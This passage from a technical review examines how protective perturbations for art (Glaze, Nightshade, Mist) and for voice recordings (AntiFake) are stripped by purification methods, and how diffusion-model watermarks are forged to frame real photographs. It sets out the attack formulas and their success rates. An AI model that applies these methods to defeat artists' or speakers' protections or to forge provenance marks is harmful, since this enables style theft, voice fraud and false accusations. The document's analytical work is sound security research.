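| Noise, then enlargement | 39, 42 | 43, 44 | 45, 44 |
| Best of the four for each picture | 57, 51 | 62, 53 | 57, 52 |

Glaze was weak even when the imitator did not try to remove the perturbation. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results would imply a score of at most 10 on their measure. They attribute the difference from their own result to the training script. The Glaze team's script produced worse imitations even from unprotected art, possibly because it ran an older version of Stable Diffusion than the Glaze paper reports. If the script explains the difference, an imitator could weaken Glaze just by using a common script, without knowing that the pictures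 were protected.

Adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it removed most of the protection provided by all three tools. Shan, Cryan and colleagues had tested a very similar process, with compression instead of noise, and found that Glaze withstood it. Switching to noise made the process work because the enlarging model had learned to clean up noise but magnified the damage from compression.

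The last row of the table overstates the imitator's success. For each picture, the researchers chose the method that raters had liked best and compared it with a single attempt from unprotected art. The best of four attempts from unprotected art would probably also score above 50. The second-to-last row is a fairer measure. Its scores of 39 to 45 mean that raters still slightly preferred imitations of unprotected work, but a difference this small would do little to help an artist who is losing commissions.

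The results behind these averages also varied widely between artists. After noise and enlargement, imitations of one contemporary artist's Glaze-protected work scored 12 for quality, while imitations of another's scored 54. The low scores tended to come from artists whom the model also imitated poorly from unprotected pictures. Artists cannot check in advance how well a tool will work for them.

The raters were not artists, unlike most raters in the Glaze study. Hönig and colleagues approached artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue that lay opinions also matter, since the general public includes people who might buy the art.

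Glaze and Mist each released a version 2 after the user study ended. Hönig and colleagues tested these versions on one contemporary artist's work by adding noise to the protected images and enlarging them. The new perturbations were more visible, and the imitations were still close to his style. They judged the results by eye and tested only one cartoon-like style, so this is much weaker evidence than the main study, but it gives no sign that the updates prevent imitation.

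### The reply from Glaze, and later attacks

The Chicago team responded with Glaze 2.1. In a published note, they write that this version protects better than earlier ones. They also write that the attack's effect varies quite a bit between styles and artists, and they agree with Hönig and colleagues about the variation between artists. They report that the code they received from Hönig and colleagues produced better pictures than their own version of the attack, and in the note they do not dispute that the attack weakened earlier versions of Glaze. Elsewhere, they say they build such tools because legal remedies can take years and may come too late.

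In 2025, another group published LightShed, which detects the perturbations and removes them. Artists' tools have to be public to be useful, so an attacker can run them on clean pictures of his own and collect pairs of protected and unprotected versions. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it, LightShed trains an autoencoder to reconstruct only the perturbation δ̂ from a protected picture. If the entropy of δ̂, a measure of how much information it contains, exceeds a threshold, the program treats the picture as protected and computes

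x_clean = x − δ̂

Glaze and Nightshade cannot reliably prevent models from training on protected art, according to the LightShed study. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reports that artists had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times by then. LightShed lets a company remove Nightshade's poison from pictures and keep them, which no method in Nightshade's original tests could do.

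An attacker may not need to collect pairs. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that general-purpose image models are sufficient, and compares this approach with LightShed and the noise-and-enlargement method. If general-purpose models are sufficient, attackers will get better removal tools whenever image models improve, even if no one is working on removal.

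*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* takes LightShed's success as a sign that current perturbations are too regular, and explores designs that are less predictable and vary more across the picture. Such perturbations should be harder to reconstruct, but they may also be less durable. In a test with only four target pictures, Liang and Wu found that targets with repeating patterns produced perturbations that survived cropping better.

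### What follows from the artist moving first

Hönig and colleagues think that better perturbations cannot solve the underlying problem, which is that the artist has to act first. She can replace the file later, but copies of the old one may remain in web archives or on the imitator's disk. The imitator can wait for a new method, try several and keep the best result, so her perturbation has to withstand every method he might use, including those designed to defeat it. Hönig and colleagues expect the same difficulty with video and sound.

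This argument shows that no perturbation can come with a guarantee. Shan, Cryan and colleagues, who built Glaze, agree, and write that they are "under no illusion" that it will remain future-proof. But the argument does not show how soon a given perturbation will fail, or how much work that will take. Delay has some value to an artist, because a perturbation that lasted a few years could protect a style while it still mattered commercially. In the Glaze survey, more than 81% of artists said that their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less concerned about the theft of their old styles. The experiments are more damaging than the argument about order, because the most successful processing methods relied on techniques that already existed when the tools came out, so a capable imitator would not have had to wait.

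Imitations of Mist-protected work scored only 9 for quality when the files were not processed first, so an imitator who trains on the files as he finds them will often get poor pictures. He may give up or choose another artist, or he may look up the problem and learn that one extra step fixes it. The value of these tools depends heavily on how often each happens, but the studies of Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth measured pictures and did not track what imitators do next.

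Large companies have to handle far more pictures, and Shan, Ding and colleagues point out that any filter against Nightshade would have to run on millions or billions of them. This makes slow removal methods unattractive, but it is less of an obstacle to a method like LightShed, which needs no new optimisation for each picture once trained. People who build these datasets already run a model over every picture to check that the caption fits, so they could probably add another pass. A company might still prefer to leave out pictures it suspects are poisoned, either to avoid the risk or because it has plenty of others. Nightshade would then have worked as a deterrent even though the company could have removed the perturbation. Download figures show that artists want this outcome, but they don't show that companies have changed what they collect.

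Whether an unreliable tool helps an artist also depends on what she would do without it. More than 95% of the artists in the Glaze survey posted their work online, and 53% of those had removed some of it or expected to. For an artist who would post her pictures anyway, Glaze takes a few minutes per picture and slightly lowers image quality, and it may put off a careless imitator. But if she would otherwise have kept her work offline, trusting Glaze could lead her to post pictures that an imitator can then copy. The Glaze team have repeatedly told users that the protection is not permanent, but this warning is useful only to artists who can still choose not to publish.

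## Recordings altered to resist voice cloning

Copying a voice takes far less material than copying an illustrator's style. Current cloning systems can work from a few seconds of speech without further training, so one clip from a social network may be enough. *AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) describes a 2019 fraud in which a caller deceived a listener by imitating the voice of a chief executive's boss and obtained more than $243,000. It also cites a 2023 case in which someone broke into a bank account by using a synthetic voice to deceive a speaker-verification system, a program that decides whether a voice belongs to the person who enrolled it.

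A speaker can add a protective perturbation to a recording before she posts it. The perturbation is meant to leave her sounding like herself but make a voice cloned from the recording sound like someone else. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines protection as successful only if the clone fools neither listeners nor machines, whereas the attacker only has to fool whichever he is targeting. Like the artist, the speaker also has to act before the attacker does.

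### From a short sample to a voice

A typical voice-cloning system converts the recording to a standard sample rate and volume, cuts out silences, and turns the sound into a spectrogram, a grid that shows the energy in each frequency band at each moment. A speaker encoder converts the spectrogram into a fixed-length embedding, usually a few hundred numbers. Developers train the encoder so that recordings of the same person get similar embeddings, whatever the person says, and recordings of different people get dissimilar ones. The synthesiser generates a new spectrogram from the embedding and a text, and a vocoder converts it into sound. Voice conversion works similarly, but takes the words from another person's recording instead of a text.

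Speaker verification uses the same kind of encoder. The system compares the embedding of a new recording with that of the enrolled voice, and accepts the speaker if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the system rejects genuine speakers at the same rate as it accepts impostors. They call this the equal error rate.

*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open cloning models. Clones became much more similar to the speaker as the sample grew from a few seconds to about 8–12 seconds, but most models gained little beyond that. This leaves speakers worse off than artists. An imitator who fine-tunes a model on an artist's work needs a number of pictures, and the protected ones among them may still degrade the imitation, but a cloner who finds ten seconds of unprotected speech can ignore every protected recording. Yu and colleagues and Fan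 and colleagues don't consider this case, because they assume the attacker cannot record the speaker and has only samples she has protected.

### Moving the speaker embedding

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Your Voice*, report the first known attempt to disrupt voice conversion with a perturbation. They worked with models that have two encoders. E_c extracts the words from a recording t, E_s extracts the voice from a recording x, and a decoder D combines them:

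F(t, x) = D(E_c(t), E_s(x))

The speaker publishes x but doesn't know t, the recording that will supply the attacker's words. The embedding attack avoids this problem by ignoring the output. It takes a recording y of another person and solves

minimise ‖E_s(x + δ) − E_s(y)‖₂ − λ · ‖E_s(x + δ) − E_s(x)‖₂

The first term pulls the embedding towards the other person's, as in the latent attack on autoencoders. The second pushes it away from the speaker's own, with a small weight, λ = 0.1. Huang and colleagues also tried comparing the converted speech, either directly or after running it through the speaker encoder again. Neither worked well on AUTOVC, one of their two models. The embedding attack worked on both and needed less computation.

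The researchers then asked listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. For the other model, listeners judged a clone made from an unprotected recording to be the same person in at least 82% of answers. With protection, they judged the clone to be definitely someone else in 41% to 58% of answers, and the effect was weaker when the researchers computed the perturbation on a substitute model. Listeners still judged the protected recordings themselves to be definitely from the same speaker in 70% to 78% of answers.

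The perturbation can explain little of the apparently better result for AUTOVC. Listeners were certain in 54% to 68% of answers that the clone was someone else, but only about 27% of answers had accepted the clone made from the unprotected recording. Huang and colleagues had selected these clones with a verification system, whose judgments evidently differed from the listeners'.

### What a listener can hear

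Huang and colleagues limited the change to the spectrogram by writing the perturbation as δ = ε · tanh(w). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no entry can change by more than ε, whatever w the optimiser finds. This is the same kind of limit usually placed on pixels in an image. ε had to stay small, because a verification system still recognised nearly all the protected recordings as the speaker's at ε = 0.075, but far fewer from 0.1 upwards.

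A limit of this kind treats every frequency alike, but hearing does not. Yu and colleagues instead penalise a perturbation according to how audible it is in each frequency band:

Σₖ W(fₖ) · |δ(fₖ)|

Here δ(fₖ) is the strength of the perturbation in the band around frequency fₖ. The weight W comes from the equal-loudness contour, a curve from listening experiments that shows how strong a tone must be at each frequency to sound equally loud. The weight falls linearly from 1 at −20 decibels to 0 at 80 decibels. If the contour is at 0 decibels in one band and 60 in another, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so for the same penalty the perturbation can be four times as strong in the second band. The paper's description of high weights as marking the bands that are hardest to hear contradicts this mapping. The mapping gives those bands low weights, as a penalty should.

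The recording matters too, because loud speech masks noise that would be obvious beside a whisper. Yu and colleagues therefore include the signal-to-noise ratio in the optimisation:

10 · log₁₀(Σ x² / Σ δ²)

If a perturbation's amplitude is a tenth of the speech's throughout, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 decibels. This ratio measures the perturbation relative to the speech, unlike a fixed pixel limit, which ignores the underlying picture. Glaze's perceptual budget similarly takes the artwork into account.

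A penalty on audible changes can still allow one that moves the embedding far enough. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) replaces the penalty with a hard limit based on a model of hearing, and clips the perturbation to that limit in the frequency domain. This resembles the projection step in PGD, with a different limit for each frequency. The method also saves time because it needs no separate stage to clean up the sound afterwards.

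### AntiFake and the unknown cloning model

Like MIRAGE, AntiFake prepares for an unknown model by attacking several known ones at once, here four encoders g with different designs and training data. In outline, it solves

maximise D(g(x + δ), g(x)) − α · M(δ)

where D is the distance between embeddings, M measures how audible the perturbation is, and α sets the balance. Pushing the embedding too far makes the synthesiser produce silence or whistling, which would alert the attacker. One version of AntiFake therefore gives little reward for moving the embedding beyond a set distance. Another pulls it towards a different real speaker. The user listens to five candidate voices and rates how different each is from her own, and the program combines her ratings with the distances between embeddings to choose the target.

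Many encoders compute an embedding for each segment of a recording and then combine them, so a few segments whose embeddings have hardly moved can limit how far the combined embedding moves. AntiFake weights each segment in inverse proportion to the distance its embedding has moved. If two segments' embeddings have moved by 1 and 3, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the optimiser works mainly on the first segment.

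Yu and colleagues generated 60,000 clones of 100 speakers with five cloning systems, and selected 600 that sounded like the speaker and had passed at least one of three verification systems. After the recordings were protected, the verification systems rejected at least 98.5% of the clones they had previously accepted. People rated how different the clones sounded from the speaker at 4.85 to 4.88 on a scale from 1 to 5.

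The next table shows how much the results depended on the choice of encoders. Each of the four open cloning systems uses one of AntiFake's encoders, while ElevenLabs is a commercial service whose encoder is secret. The first five columns of figures give the percentage of clones that verification rejected. The last column gives a neural network's estimate of the protected recording's sound quality, from 1 to 5.

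| Encoders attacked | AdaptVC | SV2TTS | YourTTS | TorToiSe | ElevenLabs | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | 99.6 | 20.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.84 |
| GE2E | 4.8 | 100 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 3.77 |
| AdaIN and GE2E | 100 | 99.8 | 3.6 | 36.8 | 88.6 | 3.62 |
| AdaIN, GE2E and H/ASP | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 24.6 | 90.6 | 3.46 |
| All four | 99.4 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 3.37 |

Yu and colleagues write that AntiFake protects more than 95% of the time even against unknown models. But when they used all four encoders, ElevenLabs was the only unknown system in the test. Tests with fewer encoders included more unknown systems, and protection against them was erratic. A perturbation computed on AdaIN and GE2E stopped 88.6% of ElevenLabs clones but only 3.6% of those from YourTTS. With a third encoder added, AntiFake still stopped only 24.6% of TorToiSe clones.

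Protecting a recording against more encoders also made it sound worse. Recordings protected against a single encoder scored around 3.8, and the originals presumably sounded at least that good, so the full perturbation probably lowered the score by 0.4 points or more. Yu and colleagues instead compare their scores with an average of 3.45 for a standard speech collection.

The tests also included attackers who knew about the perturbation. Reducing the sound's resolution, resampling it and similar operations left most of the protection in place. Filtering out high and low frequencies weakened the protection most, but garbled the speech. When an attacker searched for a counter-perturbation using a verification system's scores as feedback, only three of 100 clones passed. None of these attackers used a generative model to rebuild the recording.

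### What purification restores

Fan and colleagues gave the attacker that tool. He cannot identify the protection, but he may hear artifacts in the recording or get a poor clone, and so decides to clean the file before trying again. The main measure is speaker verification accuracy:

SVA = (1/N) · Σᵢ SV(cloneᵢ)

SV is 1 if the verification system accepts a clone as the real speaker and 0 otherwise, so a high score is good for the attacker. The tests used two systems, one comparing x-vectors and the other d-vectors, which are different kinds of embedding. Both were accurate on the test recordings, with equal error rates of 1.8% and 1.6%. The tests covered 25 speakers, six cloning models and 739 clones that had passed at least one system before protection.

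The table gives average SVA in percent, with the x-vector system first. AudioPure is an earlier purifier from 2023, and PhonePuRe is Fan and colleagues' own purifier. VoiceGuard protects recordings by altering the waveform directly, and it uses a model of hearing to hide the change.

| Protection | No purification | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15.2, 16.4 | 40.1, 45.1 | 66.0, 76.2 |
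| Huang and colleagues' embedding attack | 10.8, 10.8 | 73.4, 77.7 | 75.0, 86.1 |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6, 3.9 | 65.6, 71.2 | 72.3, 83.0 |

AntiFake resisted removal better than the other protections. The d-vector speaker verification system accepted 16.4% of clones made from AntiFake-protected recordings when the attacker did not try to remove the protection, 45.1% when the attacker used AudioPure, and 76.2% when the attacker used PhonePuRe.

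Fan and colleagues adjusted VoiceGuard and the embedding attack for each cloning model until SVA fell below 20%, so the low scores of these two methods without purification are partly a result of the test design. They ran AntiFake at its default settings, and its results varied widely by cloning model. On the four models whose encoders AntiFake includes, neither verification system accepted more than 5.9% of the clones. On the other two, OpenVoice and SeedVC, the systems accepted between 33.1% and 45.5%. This is the best available check on AntiFake's claim about unknown models, and it suggests that the ElevenLabs result was unusually good.

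Moving the speaker embedding does not hide all the information about a voice from SeedVC, which also takes some from the spectrum. VoiceGuard and the embedding attack failed completely against SeedVC, and Fan and colleagues left those results out of their averages.

AudioPure adds noise to a recording, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the protective perturbation. It was originally developed to protect a program that recognises spoken commands, which can tolerate a blurred voice as long as the word remains clear. A cloning model needs the vocal detail that blurring removes. If too little noise is added, some of the perturbation survives, but too much moves different people's embeddings closer together.

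PhonePuRe follows this step with a second diffusion model that restores detail. The model learns from pairs of clean recordings and their purified versions. Training requires no protected files, because protected and clean speech have similar embeddings after the first step. The second model also receives the average spectrogram of each phoneme, the basic unit of speech sound, where it occurs. The perturbation targets the voice and leaves the words largely intact, so the phonemes remain reliable. Most of the improvement came from the second model rather than the phoneme data. Against AntiFake, the model raised the d-vector score from 45.1% to 71.9% without phonemes and to 76.2% with them.

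Twenty people also judged 800 pairs of recordings, and to them clones made after purification sounded more like the speaker than clones made from protected files. PhonePuRe took about 1.4 seconds of computing time per second of speech. AntiFake needed an average of 197 seconds, on a different graphics card, to protect a recording of a few seconds.

Fan and colleagues also tested a speaker who adapts the perturbation to the purifier. As with PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, tracing the gradient back through every step was impractical, so they tried two shortcuts: computing the gradient as if the purifier changed nothing, and computing it through the first stage alone. With the first shortcut, the d-vector system still accepted more than 80% of the clones. That test covered one protection and one cloning model, and Fan and colleagues note that researchers have used better methods to break diffusion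 purification for images. A stronger perturbation may therefore exist, though finding it would take much more computing than AntiFake already needs.

Ning Zhang, one of AntiFake's developers, predicted in WashU Engineering's *Defending your voice against deepfakes* that the strategy would stay effective because AI remains vulnerable to perturbations, even if the engineering has to change. Purifiers are also neural networks, so they may well be vulnerable too, at least those that already exist when the speaker posts her recording.

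### Newer cloning models and commercial services

Jin and colleagues tested four protections on their 18 models, including SafeSpeech and its variant SPEC. These two did the most to make clones sound unlike the speaker, and they worked on most of the models. Running SPEC-protected recordings through DEMUCS, a widely used program for removing background noise, restored little of the likeness. Fan and colleagues also found that ordinary processing achieved little, with average SVA no higher than about 26% for filtering, smoothing and similar methods. A speaker can reasonably expect these protections to work against someone who only runs a noise remover, but not against someone who uses a purifier built for cloning.

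Jin and colleagues also found that many models cloned poorly from recordings with ordinary background noise, and they call on developers to make cloning more robust, including to perturbations. Developers have a commercial reason to do so, since customers upload noisy recordings. *Degrading Voice* (2025), a survey of voice conversion, treats the perturbation as an attack rather than as protection, with speech enhancement as the defence. It describes systems that clean the input first or train on perturbed recordings. Cloning models could therefore become resistant to protective perturbations even if no one intends to help impostors.

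There is little evidence on commercial services. The tests by Fan and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues used only open cloning models. AntiFake's 97.7% on ElevenLabs dates from 2023, and services can change without notice, as Grok's image editor may have done. The three-year-old figure is therefore weak evidence about the models a cloning service runs now, and a poor basis for deciding whether to post a recording.

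### When the defender submits the recording

In *TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the defender is a company that has developed a speech model, and the attacker has obtained a copy and sells access to it. The company suspects the service but can only use it as a customer. The company perturbs a recording of one person so that its own model clones a second person's voice from it, then submits the recording to the suspect service. If the resulting clones resemble the second person, the service is probably running the company's model or a modified copy.

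The optimisation moves the embedding much as AntiFake does, with two additions. It pulls the embedding towards y on several altered copies of the company's model, because a thief may have compressed or retrained it. It also pushes the embedding away from y on unrelated models. A perturbation that worked on every model would be ideal for AntiFake, but here innocent services would react to it too, so a reaction would not be evidence of theft.

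Someone cloning a voice at home has one protected file and can purify it, listen to the result and try again, while the operator of a stolen model receives recordings from many customers and doesn't know which one is the test. He can purify all of them, but he then pays for the extra computing and sells worse clones. Yue and colleagues report that purifying with PhonePuRe lowered the clones' sound quality by 0.42 points on a five-point scale.

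In tests by Yue and colleagues, purification with PhonePuRe cut AntiFake's success rate from 97% to 41% and SafeSpeech's from 95% to 49%, but TTS-Guard's only from 96% to 83%. They attribute the smaller drop to the company, rather than the attacker, submitting the audio. That explains why an operator might choose not to purify the audio, but in these tests it was purified. Two other differences probably matter more. PhonePuRe removed 14% of TTS-Guard's perturbation energy in the most important frequency band, compared with 71% of AntiFake's. TTS-Guard's goal is also easier to meet. The clone only has to be closer to y than to x, and the company picks two people with similar voices, whereas AntiFake has to keep the clone from being accepted as the original speaker.

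The statistics in the paper do not fit together either. On a single query, the clone was closer to y for 96.4% of the company's own models and 5.8% of unrelated ones. To reach a verdict, the company submits the recording with K different texts, counts the results closer to y, and calculates how likely such a count would be if each query were a coin toss:

score = −log₁₀ P(B ≥ count), where B is the number of heads in K tosses

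With 20 queries, Yue and colleagues accuse the service if the count is at least 14, which they say keeps the probability of a false accusation under 5%. The probability is 5.8%, so the threshold should be 15. They also report a median score of 12.4 for stolen models, but 20 results out of 20 would give a score of only 6.02.

Yue and colleagues report false accusations in 4.7% of trials, which is harder to explain. An unrelated model that gave the wrong answer on 5.8% of queries, independently each time, would almost never do so 14 times out of 20. Perhaps repeated queries with the same recording are not independent, and a few recordings produce the wrong answer from an unrelated model almost every time. More queries with those recordings would then help little, although Yue and colleagues report a rate of 0.5% or less with 40 queries and a stricter threshold. An innocent company facing such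 a test would want the accuser to use several different recordings.

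## Forged watermarks and model fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden signal that a provider puts into everything its model generates so that it can later recognise its own output. In watermark forgery, an attacker puts this signal into content that the provider did not generate. A picture with a forged watermark passes for the product of a particular company or one of its customers, much as a cloned voice passes for a person. The forger is trying to cause a false accusation, which can also happen by chance when a company's model is checked with the test that Yue and colleagues designed for stolen speech models.

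Removing a watermark hides where a picture came from. An attacker who forges one instead makes a picture appear to come from a source that had nothing to do with it, which can discredit a real photograph. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a photograph of the moon landing. A customer called Alice has generated a picture of a diving cat and posted it. The attacker copies the cat picture's watermark onto the photograph, and the provider's detector then wrongly identifies the photograph as an image that the provider's model generated for Alice. The defenders in this threat model are the provider, Alice, and anyone who relies on the photograph being real.

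Designers usually test whether a watermark survives compression, cropping and other processing. In *Forging Tree-Ring*, Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026) point out that these tests don't measure whether someone can forge the watermark.

### A mark in the starting noise

A provider can hide a watermark in a diffusion model's starting noise and recover it later by inversion, which runs the generation steps backwards from the image. Inversion works well enough with an empty prompt, so the provider does not need to store the customer's prompt.

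In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) place the mark in the noise's Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They overwrite a circular area around the lowest frequencies with a secret key k, a set of concentric rings that each have one constant value. They draw these values from a Gaussian distribution so that the noise stays close to the kind the model was trained on. The model then generates the picture as usual, and the mark influences the layout of the scene rather than adding a pattern to finished pixels.

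To check a picture, the detector inverts it, takes the Fourier transform of the recovered noise, and compares the values y in the circular area with the key:

η = (1/σ²) · Σᵢ |kᵢ − yᵢ|²

Here σ² is the variance of the recovered values. For a picture without the watermark, these values should be Gaussian noise, so η follows a noncentral χ² distribution. The detector calculates the probability p that such noise would come this close to the key, and reports a watermark if p is below a threshold.

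Tamim and colleagues used a key with 634 real and imaginary values. If these values are about as large as the noise, an unmarked picture should have an η of about 1,268, with a standard deviation of about 62. A picture with an η of 1,000 is more than four standard deviations closer to the key than expected by chance. One genuine marked picture in their tests had a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶.

The threshold for Stable Diffusion XL was p < 0.026, which an earlier calibration had set to produce 1% false positives. In theory it should produce 2.6%, so the test is slightly cautious for this model. A platform that checked a million real photographs at this setting would still wrongly flag about 10,000.

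Tree-Ring's pattern can only show that a provider's model made a picture. *Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) hides a 256-bit message that can also identify the customer. For a 512-by-512-pixel picture, Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 entries, enough for 64 copies of the message. A stream cipher encrypts the copies with a secret key, and each encrypted bit sets the sign of one noise entry, while the entry's size remains random.

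The encrypted bits look random, so the marked noise has the same distribution as ordinary noise. Yang and colleagues prove that anyone who could efficiently tell marked pictures from unmarked ones without the key could also break the cipher. The provider, who has the key, inverts the picture to estimate the noise, reads its signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. An unmarked picture should match about half the bits of a given message. To keep the false positive rate at one in a million for one customer's message, the detector must require about 65% of the bits to match.

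Yang and colleagues' proof concerns reading the mark, but a forger only has to copy its pattern of signs, which he can do without knowing what message it encodes.

### Why a public model can copy the mark

Providers that use these schemes keep their models secret, assuming this prevents others from recovering the starting noise. Müller and colleagues showed that an unrelated public model recovers it well enough. Their attacker has one watermarked picture, which another customer may have posted online, and no access to the provider's model.

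In a reprompting attack, he inverts the marked picture with the public model and uses the recovered noise to generate something else. In an imprinting attack, he starts from an existing photograph with latent code z, and looks for a change δ to the code that solves

minimise ‖inv(z + δ) − n̂‖₂

where n̂ is the noise recovered from the marked picture and inv is inversion in the public model. This is the latent attack on autoencoders with the target moved from the latent code to the starting noise.

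Protective perturbations for photographs often fail to transfer because they exploit the peculiarities of one model. Inversion relies on a similarity between models, which all learn to turn noise into similar pictures through similar latent codes. Müller and colleagues found that the attack worked better when the two models' autoencoders behaved alike, but it also transferred well between models of the same design trained separately on different data.

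The detector's tolerance for errors also helps the forger. Gaussian Shading repeats the message 64 times so that a genuine watermark survives compression, and the detector takes a majority vote among the copies. If a forgery gets only 55% of the signs right, with independent errors, the vote still recovers about 79% of the message, well above the 65% detection threshold.

Müller and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the attacker's model. The table gives the percentage of forgeries the detector accepted, first for reprompting and then for imprinting. The false positive rate was one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring.

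| Provider's model | Gaussian Shading | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on anime | 98.3, 100 | 89.6, 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 99.5, 100 | 96.8, 99 |
| PixArt-Σ | 93.4, 96 | 87.5, 84 |
| FLUX.1 | 65.6, 95 | 12.8, 23 |

FLUX.1 has a different architecture and autoencoder, and Tree-Ring's signal is weaker than Gaussian Shading's, so it makes sense that the attack worked least well on Tree-Ring with FLUX.1. Trying three prompts raised the reprompting success rate there from 12.8% to 35%, counting a success if the detector accepted any of the results. Müller and colleagues say this is enough to undermine the method. That is fair if the attacker can consult the detector, or can publish many forgeries and needs only some of them to be accepted. If the attacker has to succeed with one particular picture and can't check it first, the odds are fairly poor for this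 combination.

Imprinting also alters the photograph. The most thorough version of the attack changed pictures by about 0.25 on LPIPS, the measure of visible difference that Glaze uses, which is five times Glaze's usual limit of 0.05. Text and faces degraded most, and the researchers had to paste parts of the original back in. A photographer who kept the original file can therefore show that someone altered the marked version, but someone who sees only that version has nothing to compare it with.

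Müller and colleagues found that requiring a closer match before reporting a watermark does not work as a defence, because ordinary processing such as added noise leaves genuine marked pictures just as far from a perfect match as the forgeries. A threshold strict enough to exclude the forgeries would also exclude many genuine pictures.

Tamim and colleagues repeated the reprompting attack on Tree-Ring and Stable Diffusion XL using a free online computing service. The detector accepted all six genuinely watermarked pictures, none of six unmarked ones, and five of six forgeries. Each attack took about five and a half minutes. Six trials with a single key are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the attack works outside the original laboratory and needs no expensive hardware.

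### What other forgers need

Before Müller and colleagues' work, forgers needed many marked pictures or unusual help from the provider. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) describes a faint ripple that Tree-Ring leaves in every picture made with the same key, whatever the picture shows. An attacker can average thousands of these pictures to isolate the ripple, then add it to another image. In Müller and colleagues' comparison, averaging 5,000 pictures forged Tree-Ring's mark at least 90% of the time on all four models. The same method never forged the mark of Gaussian Shading, which uses a new key for each picture.

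In another early attack, the forger asks the provider for a watermarked picture of white noise and blends it into a photograph to transfer the watermark. If the watermark identifies the customer who requested the picture, the forged photograph can be traced to the forger. To frame someone else, the forger needs a picture that person generated, so an attack that needs only one example is especially useful.

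Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image*, also need just one marked picture, but do without a diffusion model. They reason that many different pictures can come from the same starting noise, since the prompt varies, and the detector has to map all of them back to it. Each mark should therefore correspond to a whole region of latent codes. The forger only has to move a photograph's code into that region, for which the marked picture's own code x_w serves as a guide:

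minimise ‖enc(x + δ) − enc(x_w)‖₂ + λ · ‖δ‖₂

This is almost the same latent attack that Kos and colleagues described in 2017. The attacker can use a public encoder trained on similar pictures.

To support the idea of a region, Jain and colleagues report that a flat boundary perfectly separated the codes of 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures. This is weak evidence if they used full codes, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 2,000 points in 16,384 dimensions, however the points are labelled. Their finding that moving an unmarked picture's code across the boundary made the detector report a watermark is more convincing. The attack takes less computation than imprinting, but *SemBind* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeds less often and produces worse pictures.

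Unlike all these methods, WMCopier, which Dong and colleagues presented in 2025, doesn't require the attacker to know even roughly how the watermark works. The attacker collects pictures that carry a provider's mark and trains a diffusion model on them, which learns the mark along with everything else the pictures have in common. The attacker then adds a little noise to an unmarked photograph and removes it with this model, which leaves the mark in the photograph. Dong and colleagues report that it deceived both open and commercial watermark systems, including Amazon's.

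Unlike attacks that copy the starting noise, WMCopier can target watermarks that a provider adds to finished pictures by an unpublished method. However, the attacker must collect many watermarked pictures and train a model on them. The watermark must also stay much the same from picture to picture, so a key that changes with each picture should be a serious obstacle, as it is for averaging attacks.

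Tamim and colleagues describe a newer attack, Plug-and-Plant, that needs neither training nor optimisation. It extracts a watermark and implants it in another image by regenerating the image with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. Its developers report success rates of up to 100%.

### Binding the mark to the picture's meaning

A watermark in the starting noise is easy to misuse because the same noise can produce unrelated images, just as a signature on a blank sheet would fit any text. In 2026, several groups tried to tie the watermark to something a forger cannot carry over to another image.

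SemBind ties it to what the picture shows. The provider trains a secret network, the masker, that turns a picture into a code of 1,024 bits. Pictures from the same prompt should get nearly the same code, and the codes of pictures from unrelated prompts should differ in about half their bits. Before generating a marked picture, the provider generates an unmarked one from the same prompt, computes its code, and expands the code into a mask S with an entry of +1 or −1 for every entry of the noise. It then generates the final picture from

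z′ = S ⊙ z

where z is the marked noise and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The detector computes a mask from the picture it is checking and multiplies the recovered noise by that mask. If the picture still shows what the customer asked for, the two masks nearly cancel and the mark reappears. If a forger has moved the noise to a picture of something else, about half the signs come out wrong and the mark is lost.

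Zhang and colleagues tested SemBind on Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and two later schemes, PRC and Gaussian Shading++. The attacker had the same model as the provider, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is the hardest case for the defence. The table shows the percentage of forgeries accepted without and with SemBind. The COCO prompts are plain captions of everyday photographs, and the other prompts came from Stable Diffusion users.

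| Scheme | Imprinting, COCO | Imprinting, user prompts | Reprompting, COCO | Reprompting, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 100 → 8 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 14 | 99 → 54 |
| Gaussian Shading | 100 → 10 | 100 → 7 | 99 → 6 | 100 → 60 |
| PRC | 100 → 27 | 100 → 25 | 93 → 50 | 95 → 51 |
| Gaussian Shading++ | 100 → 59 | 100 → 49 | 84 → 25 | 91 → 43 |

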